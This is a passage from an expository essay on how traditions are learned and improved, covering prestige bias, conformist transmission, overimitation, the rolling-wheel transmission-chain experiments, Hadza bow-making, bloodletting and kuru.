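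A more useful test of a taboo is whether the food is known to make people ill and what is left to eat without it. On Yasawa, people who were not pregnant regularly got ill from the main taboo fish. These fish made up about 17% of the spear catch by weight, not counting sharks and barracuda caught with hooks and lines, or turtles caught in nets. Giving them up was a real sacrifice, but women still had dozens of other kinds of fish, so a pregnant woman who needlessly gave up octopus as well could eat surgeonfish instead. The danger is greater in northern Laos, where a nursing mother's child may die if she needlessly gives up everything but rice and salt.

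## How people choose whose practices to copy

Most mothers on Yasawa learned their food taboos from their own mothers, but a learner can often choose between several people who do things differently. If she can see what each step of a practice does, she can keep the useful steps and drop the rest, so it hardly matters whom she watches. If she can't, she has to judge the people themselves or count how many do it each way.

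Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) describe several ways people choose whom to copy. Learners may watch others at work and copy whoever seems most competent, or they may look for signs of past success, such as wealth or bigger yams. They may also watch other learners and copy whoever those learners respect and pay attention to most, which is called prestige bias.

### Respect as payment for lessons

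Henrich and the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White set out the theory of prestige bias in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Suppose one hunter brings home more meat than anyone else. His success may depend on how he makes his bow, how he tracks, and even how well he sleeps, so people need to spend a lot of time near him to learn. They therefore flatter him, help him without being asked, and excuse him from some duties. In return he lets them watch. Once many people do this, a newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can see which man everyone defers to and start by copying him.

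Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. People also defer to a bully, but only because they fear him, so their deference is no sign that he knows anything useful.

In *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) review research on copying respected people. They point out that if everyone defers to the same hunter, each person has little chance of being taught, so deferring may not benefit them much. They also stress that copying respected people is a useful shortcut for newcomers only if those people really are more skilled.

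The evidence that respected people are more skilled is strongest for hunting. Among the Hadza, men with a reputation as good hunters shot more accurately, pulled stronger bows and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters were more respected. But another study of the Tsimane found no link between a man's importance in his village and his knowledge of medicinal plants. That study was not a fair test, because the men villagers named as important mostly held formal positions, and the researchers counted the most common answer about each plant as correct.

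Nobody tested what the Fijian wise women knew about medicinal plants. This is a serious gap, because medicine is a subject in which people need help choosing a teacher. It is much harder to see whether a herb cured someone than how much meat a hunter brings home.

### Tests with children and adults

Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one whom bystanders watched and one whom they ignored. The children were more likely to share the watched adult's preferences for foods, drinks and objects. In a later experiment, which Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, children aged two to seven saw adults take some useless steps while getting stickers from a puzzle box. The children copied the useless steps just as often from an adult whom others had ignored as from one whom others had watched. They were equally willing to copy an adult who said she had got no stickers.

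In another study, five-year-olds copied more useless steps from their head teacher than from a stranger or a visiting researcher. But a head teacher also has authority over children, so this may not have been prestige bias.

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) gave 269 adults an online quiz of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Players were in groups of up to ten and could answer for themselves or use another player's answer. For the first 40 questions, players in some groups could see one another's scores before choosing whom to copy, and they chose the highest scorer available 94% of the time.

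For the other 60 questions, some of these players could no longer see scores but could look up how often each person had been copied earlier. They clearly preferred this information to an arbitrary ID number. Players who could still look up scores preferred the scores. People therefore used prestige when it reflected real success and they had no better information, as Henrich and Gil-White would expect.

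In the remaining groups, players never saw any scores. They had at first chosen whom to copy by ID number, so popularity didn't indicate skill. They later showed no clear preference for popular players, although the estimate was in that direction. The three best players in the whole experiment, who each scored over 90%, were in these groups, but others copied them only two, three and five times. Even outstanding players may gain no prestige when nobody can see who is succeeding.

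People were less careful in an earlier experiment. Players designed virtual arrowheads and were shown made-up figures for how long others had spent looking at each design. They used these times, and when the real scores appeared, they relied on both about equally. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the players may have got used to the viewing times before they saw any scores.

Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that there is "mixed support" for prestige bias. They think people use it mainly when a task is difficult and matters to them. In one study, people didn't like quotations any more when researchers attributed them to famous people such as Van Gogh rather than to an invented "Winston Perkins", but people can decide for themselves whether they like a quotation. Anthropologists' descriptions of 60 cultures support a link between prestige and skill, but seldom mention people preferring to copy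 prestigious people. Earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for this preference.

### Copying the charm along with the bow

A learner who doesn't know why a hunter succeeds can't tell which of his habits to leave out. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured copying a wide range of successful people's habits. Someone who copies a hunter's bow, bedtime and magic charm will probably pick up something useful, and the charm does little harm. Copying this broadly stops being a good idea when the useless habits take a lot of time or resources, or are dangerous.

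The tendency to copy people who are popular in general may also explain why people listen to celebrities on subjects the celebrities know nothing about. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this with a similar quiz and 397 people. Players preferred to copy someone whom others had copied on the same topic, such as art history. Without that information, they preferred someone popular across all topics to someone popular on a different one. They still preferred choosing by popularity on a different topic to choosing by an arbitrary ID number.

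Even that last choice was reasonable, because scores on one topic predicted scores on another, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.55. Prestige from another field misleads people who have no better guide when the two skills are unrelated. For example, a fine boat-builder may know nothing about which herbs are safe in pregnancy. Prestige in the right field can also mislead people. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite an experiment in which anti-vaccination messages seemed to influence people's decisions especially strongly when they came from doctors.

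Respect for a skill can also outlast its usefulness. The Tsimane still respected good hunters after hunting had become less important, but schooling and fluent Spanish, not hunting ability, now gave a man more influence in village meetings. Jiménez and Mesoudi therefore expect older people to be good models when conditions are stable and younger people to be better ones when conditions change rapidly.

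People may also overlook good models because those models belong to another group. *Copy the In-group* describes an experiment that randomly assigned Americans to teams. When choosing whom to copy, they gave more weight to being on the same team than to how reliable or competent someone seemed. Burke, who disliked depending on the Yandruwandha, made a much worse mistake of this kind.

### Following the majority

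Learners who can't judge which individuals to copy can follow the majority. In conformist transmission, they adopt the majority's practice with a probability greater than the majority's share. If 70% of a village soaks its cassava for three days, a newcomer who copies one villager at random has a 70% chance of doing the same, while a conformist has a higher chance.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson devised the standard model, which Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend to more than two practices. In the simplest version there are two, and each learner looks at three people chosen at random. The share who follow one of the practices changes as follows:

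*p′* = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Here *p* is the practice's share of the population now, and *p′* is its share in the next generation. *D* is the strength of conformity. When two of the three people do the same thing, a learner who copied one of the three at random would do it too two-thirds of the time, and conformity raises this chance to 2/3 + *D*/3. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing. The term 2*p* − 1 is positive for the majority's practice and negative for the minority's, so the majority's practice becomes more common and the minority's becomes rarer.

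The formula follows from the mixed samples. A learner meets two followers of the practice and one non-follower with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and conformity then raises her chance of adopting it by *D*/3. She meets one follower and two non-followers with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and conformity then lowers her chance by *D*/3. Weighting each effect by its probability and adding them gives a net change of *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

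If *D* = 0.3, a practice that 60% of people follow gains 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144 in one generation, so it rises to 61.4%. A practice at 40% loses the same amount and falls to 38.6%. After 13 generations, the first practice would be above 90% and the second below 10%.

The formula has no term for whether a practice works. If 60% of mothers starve themselves after giving birth, conformity spreads that custom as fast as it would spread a good one. Conformity also holds back improvements, since every improvement starts out rare. A new practice followed by 1% of people falls to about 0.7% in one generation. To keep it at 1%, some other force, such as payoff-biased copying, would have to increase its following by over 40% each generation.

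Conformity can be useful because most changes to a good recipe make it worse. If nearly everyone in a village lets the cassava dough stand for two days, conformity makes one woman's dangerous shortcut less likely to spread. It also keeps villages different from one another when people move between them. If newcomers brought their old customs and nothing favoured the local ones, those differences would fade. The differences matter to Henrich's argument that groups with better customs outdo their neighbours.

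### Do people really conform this much?

Psychologists have known since Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s that people often go along with a majority. Showing that they do so disproportionately to its size is harder. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, tested this at Edinburgh Zoo, where visitors could write or draw answers to questions on cards for the chance of a small prize. The researchers varied how many of the 16 sample cards on display had written answers, from none to all. Visitors were more likely to write when more of the samples were written, but only roughly in proportion.

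Visitors did not know how the winners would be chosen, and Boyd and Richerson expect people to conform most when they are uncertain. But the competition may also have tempted some visitors to stand out. Choosing to draw a monkey instead of describing it also carried no risk of harm.

Claidière and colleagues also review earlier experiments. In one, most players of a virtual game ignored what others did, and the rest either copied a behavior in proportion to how common it was or conformed slightly. In another, people copied an odd way of putting away a keyboard cover disproportionately often only when a very large majority did it. The researchers in a third study found "no satisfactory evidence" that people have a conformist bias.

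Other results give more support to the idea that people conform to the majority. Denton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of several lines was longest, and conformed more strongly when there were more lines to choose from. If people guessed at random, about half would choose each of two options but only a sixth would choose each of six, so when half choose the same one of six, it may be the right answer. Tests with only two options may therefore underestimate how much people conform in ordinary life.

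Researchers have also looked for conformity in how practices spread through whole populations, where it should make adoption follow an S-shaped curve over time. Acerbi and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, argue that such a curve can appear without conformity, for instance if people copy only a particular group, such as elders. Another team reran their simulations with different assumptions and found that conformity was by far the most likely cause of the curve.

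*Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* uses a model to argue that enforcing norms does more than conformity to maintain differences between cultures. So even if people do conform, conformity may not be what keeps most traditions going. This fits Yasawa, where a woman who ate a taboo fish could expect a scolding. But enforcement, like conformity, can preserve bad customs as easily as good ones.

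### Copying steps that do nothing

Once a learner has chosen a model, she has to decide how much of the demonstration to copy. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, then put it through an opening in the front to reach the reward. The first step achieved nothing because of a barrier inside the box.

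The chimpanzees usually copied both actions when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the first when it was transparent and they could see the barrier. The children copied both actions with either box. Copying demonstrated steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal is called overimitation. The chimpanzees' behaviour shows that humans are not the only animals that copy every step of an opaque procedure. The children were unusual because they kept doing so when they could see that a step was pointless.

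In a 2007 study, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from overimitating. They first taught three- to five-year-olds to spot unnecessary actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it, and praised them for getting it right. The children still copied useless actions on new puzzle boxes, even when they thought the test was over and even after the researchers told them to leave out anything unnecessary. The researchers concluded that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, they automatically assume that the action is needed to make it work.

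In *Culturing Belief*, Levy (2022) argues that a learner does better to take a skill on trust when she can't see why it works, because she is likely to drop a step that matters if she tries to analyse it. He cites evidence that children pay attention to whether an action is deliberate. Many copied a woman who switched on a light with her forehead while her hands were free, but far fewer did so if her hands had been occupied. Adults also copy unnecessary actions, though in one experiment they stopped when they learned that the demonstrator was a novice.

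The main alternative explanation is that people overimitate to fit in or to please the demonstrator. In an experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, children saw one adult take unnecessary steps to open a box and another open it without them. They copied more of the unnecessary steps if the adult who had used them was in the room. These children had seen that the steps were unnecessary, so they probably weren't adding them out of caution. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adapted the same design to look for social motives in adults.

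Neither explanation covers all the results. A wish to please doesn't easily explain why the children Lyons tested kept the useless steps after the researchers had asked them to leave those steps out, and a mistaken belief about how the box works doesn't explain why it mattered who was watching. The difference is important for real practices because someone who believes every step is necessary will perform them all when she is alone, while someone who performs them to please others may skip some. Cassava dough, for example, stands for two days in a woman's own house, where she may be the only one who knows if she uses it early.

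### When copying finds good practices

Copying rules can pick out good practices only if someone, at some point, can see which ones work. When people can see results directly, they do best by relying on those results. In the simulations from *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, groups facing a problem with one best solution found it fastest by copying their most successful member and more slowly by copying the majority.

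Having several people to learn from also helps. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which newcomers learned tasks such as tying complex knots from earlier participants. Groups improved much more when each newcomer could watch five people instead of one. Someone with five teachers can choose the best knot or combine parts of several, but only if she can see whether a knot holds.

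When the results of a practice are hard to see, people can copy what the majority does. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* shows that this is highly effective if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and they decide independently. Suppose 25 women independently choose between two recipes, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the safer one. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. If all 25 learned their recipe from the same grandmother, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, because they are all repeating her choice. And if each woman has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because the harmful recipe tastes better, the majority of 25 independent women will be wrong about 85% of the time.

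Conformity makes people's choices less independent of one another. The first people to settle in a valley may each try something different, but once their children follow the majority, later generations add to the number of followers without adding any evidence that the practice works. A newcomer who finds 500 people preparing a root in the same way may be looking at the result of a few early choices.

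Prestige is a good guide if people earned it through success at the same kind of task, in conditions that still hold. It is least reliable when luck can be mistaken for skill. Suppose 80% of sick people recover without treatment, and one healer gives them a useless herb while another has a remedy that raises the figure to 90%. If a villager watches each of them treat ten patients, the first healer will do at least as well as the second about 38% of the time. If she and her neighbours then send their children to learn from him, newcomers will have a reason to respect him that doesn't depend on whether his herb works.

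## Whether a technique can improve without anyone understanding it

Copying can preserve a practice that nobody understands. It is less obvious how copying could improve one unless somebody works out why some versions are better than others, as the insight account requires. Researchers study this with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant receives the previous participant's solutions and passes on their own. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, mentions chains in which participants worked on paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. The most debated work with transmission chains used a wheel.

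### A wheel on a sloping track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with university students in Lille. Each student tried to make a wheel roll about a metre down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. The student chose an arrangement on a computer, and an experimenter set up the real wheel and released it.

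The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The closer the weights are to the axle, the lower the moment of inertia and the easier the wheel is to set spinning. If the centre of mass starts high and towards the downhill side, it falls as the wheel begins to turn, which helps the wheel speed up. Students have to trade one off against the other, because they can move the centre of mass only by sliding at least one weight outwards, which makes the wheel harder to spin.

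The students worked in chains of five, with five tries each. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid students partly according to how well the next person did, which gave the students a reason to pass on good wheels.

Across the 14 chains, on the last try, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains had closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

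After their five tries, students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The first students in each chain got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth students 4.5, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing. The wheels had improved a great deal, but the students at the end of a chain seemed to know no more about them than those at the beginning.

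The experiment shows that the wheels could get faster without any growth in students' understanding, but not that they could have improved with no understanding at all. Students favoured symmetrical wheels and wheels whose centre of mass was high and on the downhill side, and Derex's team accepted that these hunches must have sped up the search.

### Passing on a theory with the wheel

In another 14 chains, students also wrote the next person a short explanation of what made the wheel fast, so a student who had grasped one of the principles could pass it on. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding also barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test.

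Most of the explanations were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited an explanation, only six received one that covered both properties. Fifteen received one about moment of inertia alone, 17 one about centre of mass alone, and 18 an irrelevant one. Students who had read only that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, symmetrical wheels. Compared with students who received no explanation, they did better on the test questions about inertia but worse on those about centre of mass. Students who had read only about centre of mass showed the opposite pattern.

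This is probably because a theory about one property kept students from trying the wheels that would have taught them about the other. Some students who had received no theory happened to build only symmetrical wheels, and they too understood inertia better than centre of mass. Because the wheel has only two important properties, better understanding of one roughly offset worse understanding of the other. A bow has many more important properties, and knowing more about one would hardly make up for overlooking all the others.

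In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly with 200 people. They gave 160 of them one of four theories: a correct one, one about inertia only, one about centre of mass only, or a misleading one that the vertical weights should be farther out than the horizontal ones. The other 40 received no theory. Everyone then had five tries with accurate speeds and a final try for triple the money, and wrote down what they now believed.

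At the end, 30% of those who had received the misleading theory gave it as their own, and 45% of those who had received the correct theory gave that one. Nobody without a theory came up with either. Passing on explanations therefore preserved a truth that people would probably not have discovered in five tries, but it also preserved a mistake. People were about equally willing to change their first wheel whichever theory they had read, so they could not tell a good theory from a bad one before using it. Having a theory changed which kinds of wheels they tried, without reducing how many different ones they tried.

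On the final try, people with the misleading theory did about as well as those with no theory, while people with the correct theory or the inertia theory did better. Many kept the wrong explanation even though they could see each wheel's speed.

Experts can get stuck in the same way. Derex and colleagues describe how early jet engineers attached the turbine blades to a central disc at a point that let too much heat reach the disc, so they had to make it from a heavy, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to solve the problem by attaching the blades farther from their hot part. They presumably understood heat well enough, but they had inherited a design in which the position of the joint did not look like something to change.

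### Whether understanding grew after all

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that people need technical reasoning even to learn a technique from someone else. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their team criticises the test used in the Lille study. One of its three possible answers, "no difference", was never correct. Students who assumed that all three should come up equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those marks. This would have lowered scores throughout each chain and made any growth in understanding harder to detect.

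The team built its own wheel in Lyon, with a steel axle instead of a wooden one, and wrote two new tests of 24 questions. Each question had four possible answers, none of which was "no difference". The researchers also tested people who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

The objection to the original test is reasonable, but the new result does not show that better understanding produced the faster wheels. People late in a chain inherit better wheels and may learn from them what makes a wheel fast. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, cite evidence from Lyon that reproducing someone else's wheel can improve a person's understanding. People in Lyon also came to understand the wheel better by using it without seeing anyone else's arrangements.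 Their understanding might therefore have come partly from practice.

The researchers in Lille also paid students for fast wheels and kept men and women in separate chains, while those in Lyon did neither. Each team found what its own theory predicted, so there was good reason for an independent team to repeat the experiment.

Högberg and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. In six chains, an experimenter twice asked participants to explain their reasoning while they worked. In another six, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference, but with only six chains of each kind, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

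Högberg and colleagues measured understanding in two ways, and the results disagreed. Scores on the Lille test without the "no difference" answer had no clear relation to how fast people's wheels were. The other measure was a mark out of four for the theory that each participant wrote for the next. These marks rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels tended to write better theories. They conclude that the Lille test was a poor measure, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

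Everyone after the first person in a chain had read the previous person's theory before writing one, so the theories' marks may have risen partly because people repeated good explanations they had been given. Someone can repeat a correct sentence about weights and axles without being able to use it. The theories and the wheels both improved along the chains, so the link between them does not show which caused the other. The quality of the theories fell in the last generation, probably because those participants knew that nobody would read them.

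Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task measures cognition at all. The experimenters record which arrangements people choose, but not how they arrive at them. Participants move sliders on a screen and never touch the wheel. Some in Gothenburg did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. The participants had also all learned some physics at school. Learning to make bows is very different, because people handle them from childhood and their next meal may depend on the result. These objections apply equally to the conclusions from Lyon and Lille.

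### Taking away the thing to be understood

Giving people a technique that nobody could understand is a better test of whether techniques can improve without understanding. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in two online experiments with 900 people, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. The manuscript is undated and does not appear in Derex's list of *publications*, which runs to 2025, but in it the researchers thank an editor and two anonymous reviewers for their comments.

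The researchers put 450 people into each experiment, in chains of five. They divided the chains equally between three versions of the task:

- People adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
- People adjusted four sliders and saw only how much money they had earned. Each setting paid exactly what the matching wheel would have paid, but nobody told them about a wheel.
- People adjusted the same four sliders, but the researchers had shuffled the payments at random among the settings. Each setting always paid the same amount within a chain, so people could repeat a good one, but nothing about it could help them predict what any other setting would pay.

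In the last version, people could know only that something works, the most basic of the four kinds of knowledge described earlier. They could still make progress by keeping the best setting so far and trying others, but improvements become rarer as the search goes on. If someone has tried *n* settings at random, the chance that the next will beat them all is 1/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties. That is one in six after five tries and one in 25 after 24.

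In the first experiment, people earned more for faster wheels, up to 40 pence a try. In the second, they earned more for slower ones, as long as the wheel still rolled to the end. Average earnings rose along the chains in all three versions of each experiment.

| Version of the task | Rise per generation, fast wheels (pence per try) | Rise per generation, slow wheels (pence per try) |
|---|---|---|
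| Wheel that people could watch | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Sliders with the wheel's payments | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Sliders with shuffled payments | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Earnings rose faster in some versions than in others, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A technique can therefore improve even when there is nothing about it to understand. Neither the Lille nor the Lyon experiment could have shown this.

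Reasoning did seem to help people earn more overall. In the first experiment, people using sliders earned about 11 pence more per try when the payments followed the wheel's physics than when they were shuffled. Some of this gain was luck. People tend to start with symmetrical settings, perhaps because they look neat, and symmetrical wheels always rolled, whereas only 32% of the others did. To remove this advantage in the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight twice as heavy as the others, so that symmetrical settings no longer paid better than average.

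The advantage in the second experiment was only 3.9 pence per try. Four handovers with shuffled payments raised earnings by about the same amount (4 × 0.97 pence). By this measure, having a pattern to reason about raised earnings roughly as much as four generations of keeping whatever happened to work.

The advantage came mainly in the first three generations, after which earnings levelled off. The best settings were close to ones that stopped the wheel from rolling, so people who had correctly worked out which direction to adjust the settings earned nothing more and more often. A rough idea of how the wheel worked was enough to find the right area, but not to choose between settings within it. In the first experiment, the best settings were in a safer area, and the advantage lasted.

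Even the 3.9 pence may not be entirely due to reasoning. When payments follow the wheel's physics, nearby settings tend to pay similar amounts. A person who moved one slider a little at a time and kept any change that paid better could do well without any theory. Shuffling the payments prevents both this tinkering and reasoning. Most real techniques are more like the unshuffled wheel, so blind tinkering probably works better on them than it did on the shuffled sliders.

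In both experiments, people who watched the wheel earned no more overall than people who had only sliders. Knowing it was a wheel, they started with better guesses, more often choosing lopsided arrangements that would speed it up in the first experiment or slow it down in the second. But by the end, people with only sliders had found the same kinds of setting.

These results cast doubt on the claim that improving tools depends on a special capacity for technical reasoning. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, had already asked whether technical reasoning is a distinct way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning applied to objects. The results fit the second possibility better. They do not show that ideas about physics are useless in general, because everyone began with a finished wheel and only had to adjust it. Saral and colleagues suggest that inventing something new,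 or finding a new use for something old, may require more reasoning than adjusting an existing object.

### What Hadza bow-makers know about bows

Most participants in the wheel experiments were students or people recruited online, and none had much at stake. Heyes warns against assuming that people elsewhere use technical reasoning the same way. For example, children in Vanuatu copy pointless steps more faithfully than American children do. The interviews by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood with Hadza bow-makers are valuable because these men make their own bows and get most of their meat with them.

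The 64 men came from five camps and were between 15 and 77 years old. Hadza boys start imitating bow-making as young as three, according to ASU News. Harris and Wood asked the men how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise, then compared their answers with what engineers and experimenters have found. One question was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. If the string sits farther out, it pushes the arrow over a shorter distance, which usually makes the arrow slower.

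The men understood only some of these trade-offs. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no one stood out as knowing much more than the rest. Other bow-makers' opinion of a man's skill did not seem to depend on how well he understood cause and effect in bows. If making bows depended mainly on such understanding, the most experienced and respected makers should have had more of it.

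These results fit the selection account better than a strong version of the insight account, but Harris thinks the two are compatible. He says the men were more likely to understand some important features of their bows and arrows than others. The Gothenburg team's criticism of the Lille test also applies to these interviews.

The interviews are also better evidence of how people keep a good design than of how they improve one, because nobody observed the Hadza bow as it improved. A man who inherits a well-tested design can make a good bow by following custom, and he may never need to know what would happen if he set the string farther out.

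### When the results take years to appear

According to the 2024 review, selectively copying successful solutions is enough for techniques to improve over generations. Saral and colleagues' experiment with shuffled sliders supports this, but its conditions were unusually good for selective copying. Participants got an exact score almost immediately after every try, and the score measured the only thing that mattered. The researchers had also told everyone that the same setting would always yield the same amount.

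An archer comparing two bows is in a similar position. Wind and his aim affect the result, but he can shoot again. The wheel experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people could have improved bows, and perhaps kayaks, with only a partial idea of why their changes worked.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about food and medicine. In Lille, each student's session took about 20 minutes, so a chain could complete its 25 tries in less than two hours. If each try took 15 years to show its effect, 25 tries in a row would take 375 years. Many families can try different recipes at the same time, but somebody still has to notice which families did better and remember what they ate. On Yasawa, the fish taboos prevent so few poisonings that most women would never see any benefit in their own lives and would learn little by comparing themselves with a few friends.

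Selective copying also improves only what people can see. With the wheel, the visible result and the important one were the same. With cassava they can differ. The quicker recipe of Henrich's imaginary mother removed the bitterness but not all the cyanide. If her neighbours copied the best results they could see, her recipe would spread, and further copying could make it more dangerous with each generation. Copying could still favour the safer recipe if families or villages that used it did visibly better over many years, but this would be much slower and less reliable than comparing two wheels.

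This does not make the insight account more convincing for such practices, because people also need feedback to reason well. The people with unshuffled sliders worked out the pattern by watching their earnings change. If they had waited 15 years for each payment, they would have had almost nothing to reason from. They could still have drawn on experience with something similar, like the people who knew from the start that they were adjusting a wheel. West Africans who already knew how to make toxic yams safe had such experience when bitter cassava arrived.

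## How common useless and harmful traditions are

Nobody knows what share of traditional practices do any good, because no one has classified each practice in a random sample as useful, useless or harmful. Sceptics argue that without such a sample, successes such as cassava processing and the Fijian fish taboos provide little evidence about traditions in general.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole class by the members that lasted long enough to be seen. Some customs that ruined their followers vanished with them before any ethnographer arrived. Writers choose their examples from the customs that remain, and they prefer the ones that scientists have confirmed to be useful. Suppose a region has 1,000 unexplained customs, 30 of them are useful, and scientists have confirmed ten of those. A book could describe those ten accurately, but it could contain the same ten if 600 of the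 customs were useful, so its examples don't show how common useful customs are.

Richerson and Boyd (2005), who support the selection account, write in *Not By Genes Alone* that they usually had to use examples in which a single process was arguably dominant, and that the relative importance of the various processes in real cases is "scarcely known". Such examples are a reasonable way to explain how a process works, but they can't show how often it produces something good.

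In *Sick Societies* (1992), the American anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that his colleagues assumed long-standing customs must be adaptive, so they looked for benefits and passed over harm. An ethnographer who sees a painful ritual can nearly always suggest that it holds the group together. If nobody tests the suggestion, the ritual is counted as useful. Edgerton also described conversations in which members of small traditional societies admitted to mixed feelings, or even disgust, about their customs.

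Edgerton chose his examples too, so *Sick Societies* can't show that most customs are harmful. He also counted widespread suffering as a sign that a society was failing, which is a broader test than health, survival and reproduction, because people may hate a custom that keeps them alive. Kirkus Reviews found circular reasoning in the book's later chapters on why societies collapse. But his complaint about his colleagues doesn't depend on those chapters. If his colleagues expected customs to be useful, the number they called useful is not a fair count.

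### Bloodletting

For centuries, doctors in Europe drew blood to treat all kinds of illness. Bloodletting helps with a few conditions, such as haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron, but it did most patients no good and often harmed them. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, consider three possible reasons it spread: it worked, respected ancient physicians recommended it, or people find the idea attractive.

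Many unrelated peoples around the world have practiced bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways, according to a search of eHRAF, a large database of ethnographic writing. Most of them can't have taken the idea from Greek or Roman physicians. If they had adopted it because it worked, they should have agreed more about what it cured.

Miton and colleagues then ran transmission chains in the United States, in which people retold stories in sequence. Stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common treatments, and the versions that lasted best were also the most common worldwide. In another experiment, a story about someone who cut himself by accident could turn into a story about bloodletting as people retold it. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, links this to a strong intuition that good and bad things pass in and out of the body and affect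 health. If something bad is making a person ill, letting it out seems sensible.

Retelling a story is very different from letting someone open a vein, and the Americans may already have heard of bloodletting. The ethnographic evidence does not have these weaknesses, and the two kinds of evidence together make a good case that a treatment can spread widely because it seems plausible.

Doctors who bled their patients also saw many of them recover, as most sick people do. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published a comparison of 77 people with pneumonia. Of the 41 patients bled in the first four days, 18 died, compared with nine of the 36 bled later. The groups were small enough for the difference to be chance, and all of Louis's patients were bled, so he could not compare them with untreated ones. Still, he could not find the large benefit that his colleagues took for granted, though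 they had bled vast numbers of people without making such a count.

### Kuru

Kuru is a fatal brain disease that struck the Fore, a farming people in the highlands of New Guinea. Its victims trembled and lost their balance, and most died within about a year. Between 1957 and 1968 it killed more than 1,100 of the roughly 8,000 South Fore. Most of the adults who died were women.

The Fore ate their dead relatives as an act of mourning. Women and children usually ate the brain, which was the most infectious part. Kuru comes from prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. The epidemic probably began early in the twentieth century, when mourners ate someone who had developed a prion disease by chance. After that, each person who died of kuru could infect her mourners. The custom had become deadly although people followed it as before, and they could not have foreseen the danger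 from its earlier effects.

Some children fell ill about five years after they caught the infection, while some adults stayed well for more than fifty years. People who ate at the same funeral might therefore die decades apart. The Fore searched hard for the cause of the deaths, but they blamed sorcerers and so had no reason to suspect the funerals.

Australian officials and missionaries suppressed the practice during the 1950s, before anyone had shown that it spread kuru. The disease then disappeared among young children, and the youngest victims were older every year. No known victim was born after about 1960. This pattern, along with experiments in which injections of brain tissue gave chimpanzees the disease, convinced researchers that the funerals had spread it. People already infected kept dying until 2005 or 2009.

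The officials broke Chesterton's rule by banning the custom because it appalled them, without studying its purpose, and they saved a great many lives. A defender of tradition could fairly answer that the custom was too young to have a long record. Older Fore told the anthropologists Shirley Lindenbaum and Robert Glasse that their people had taken it up from neighbours within living memory. But a Fore child born in 1940 would have seen only that the adults around her had always done it.

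### Hunting by the cracks in a bone

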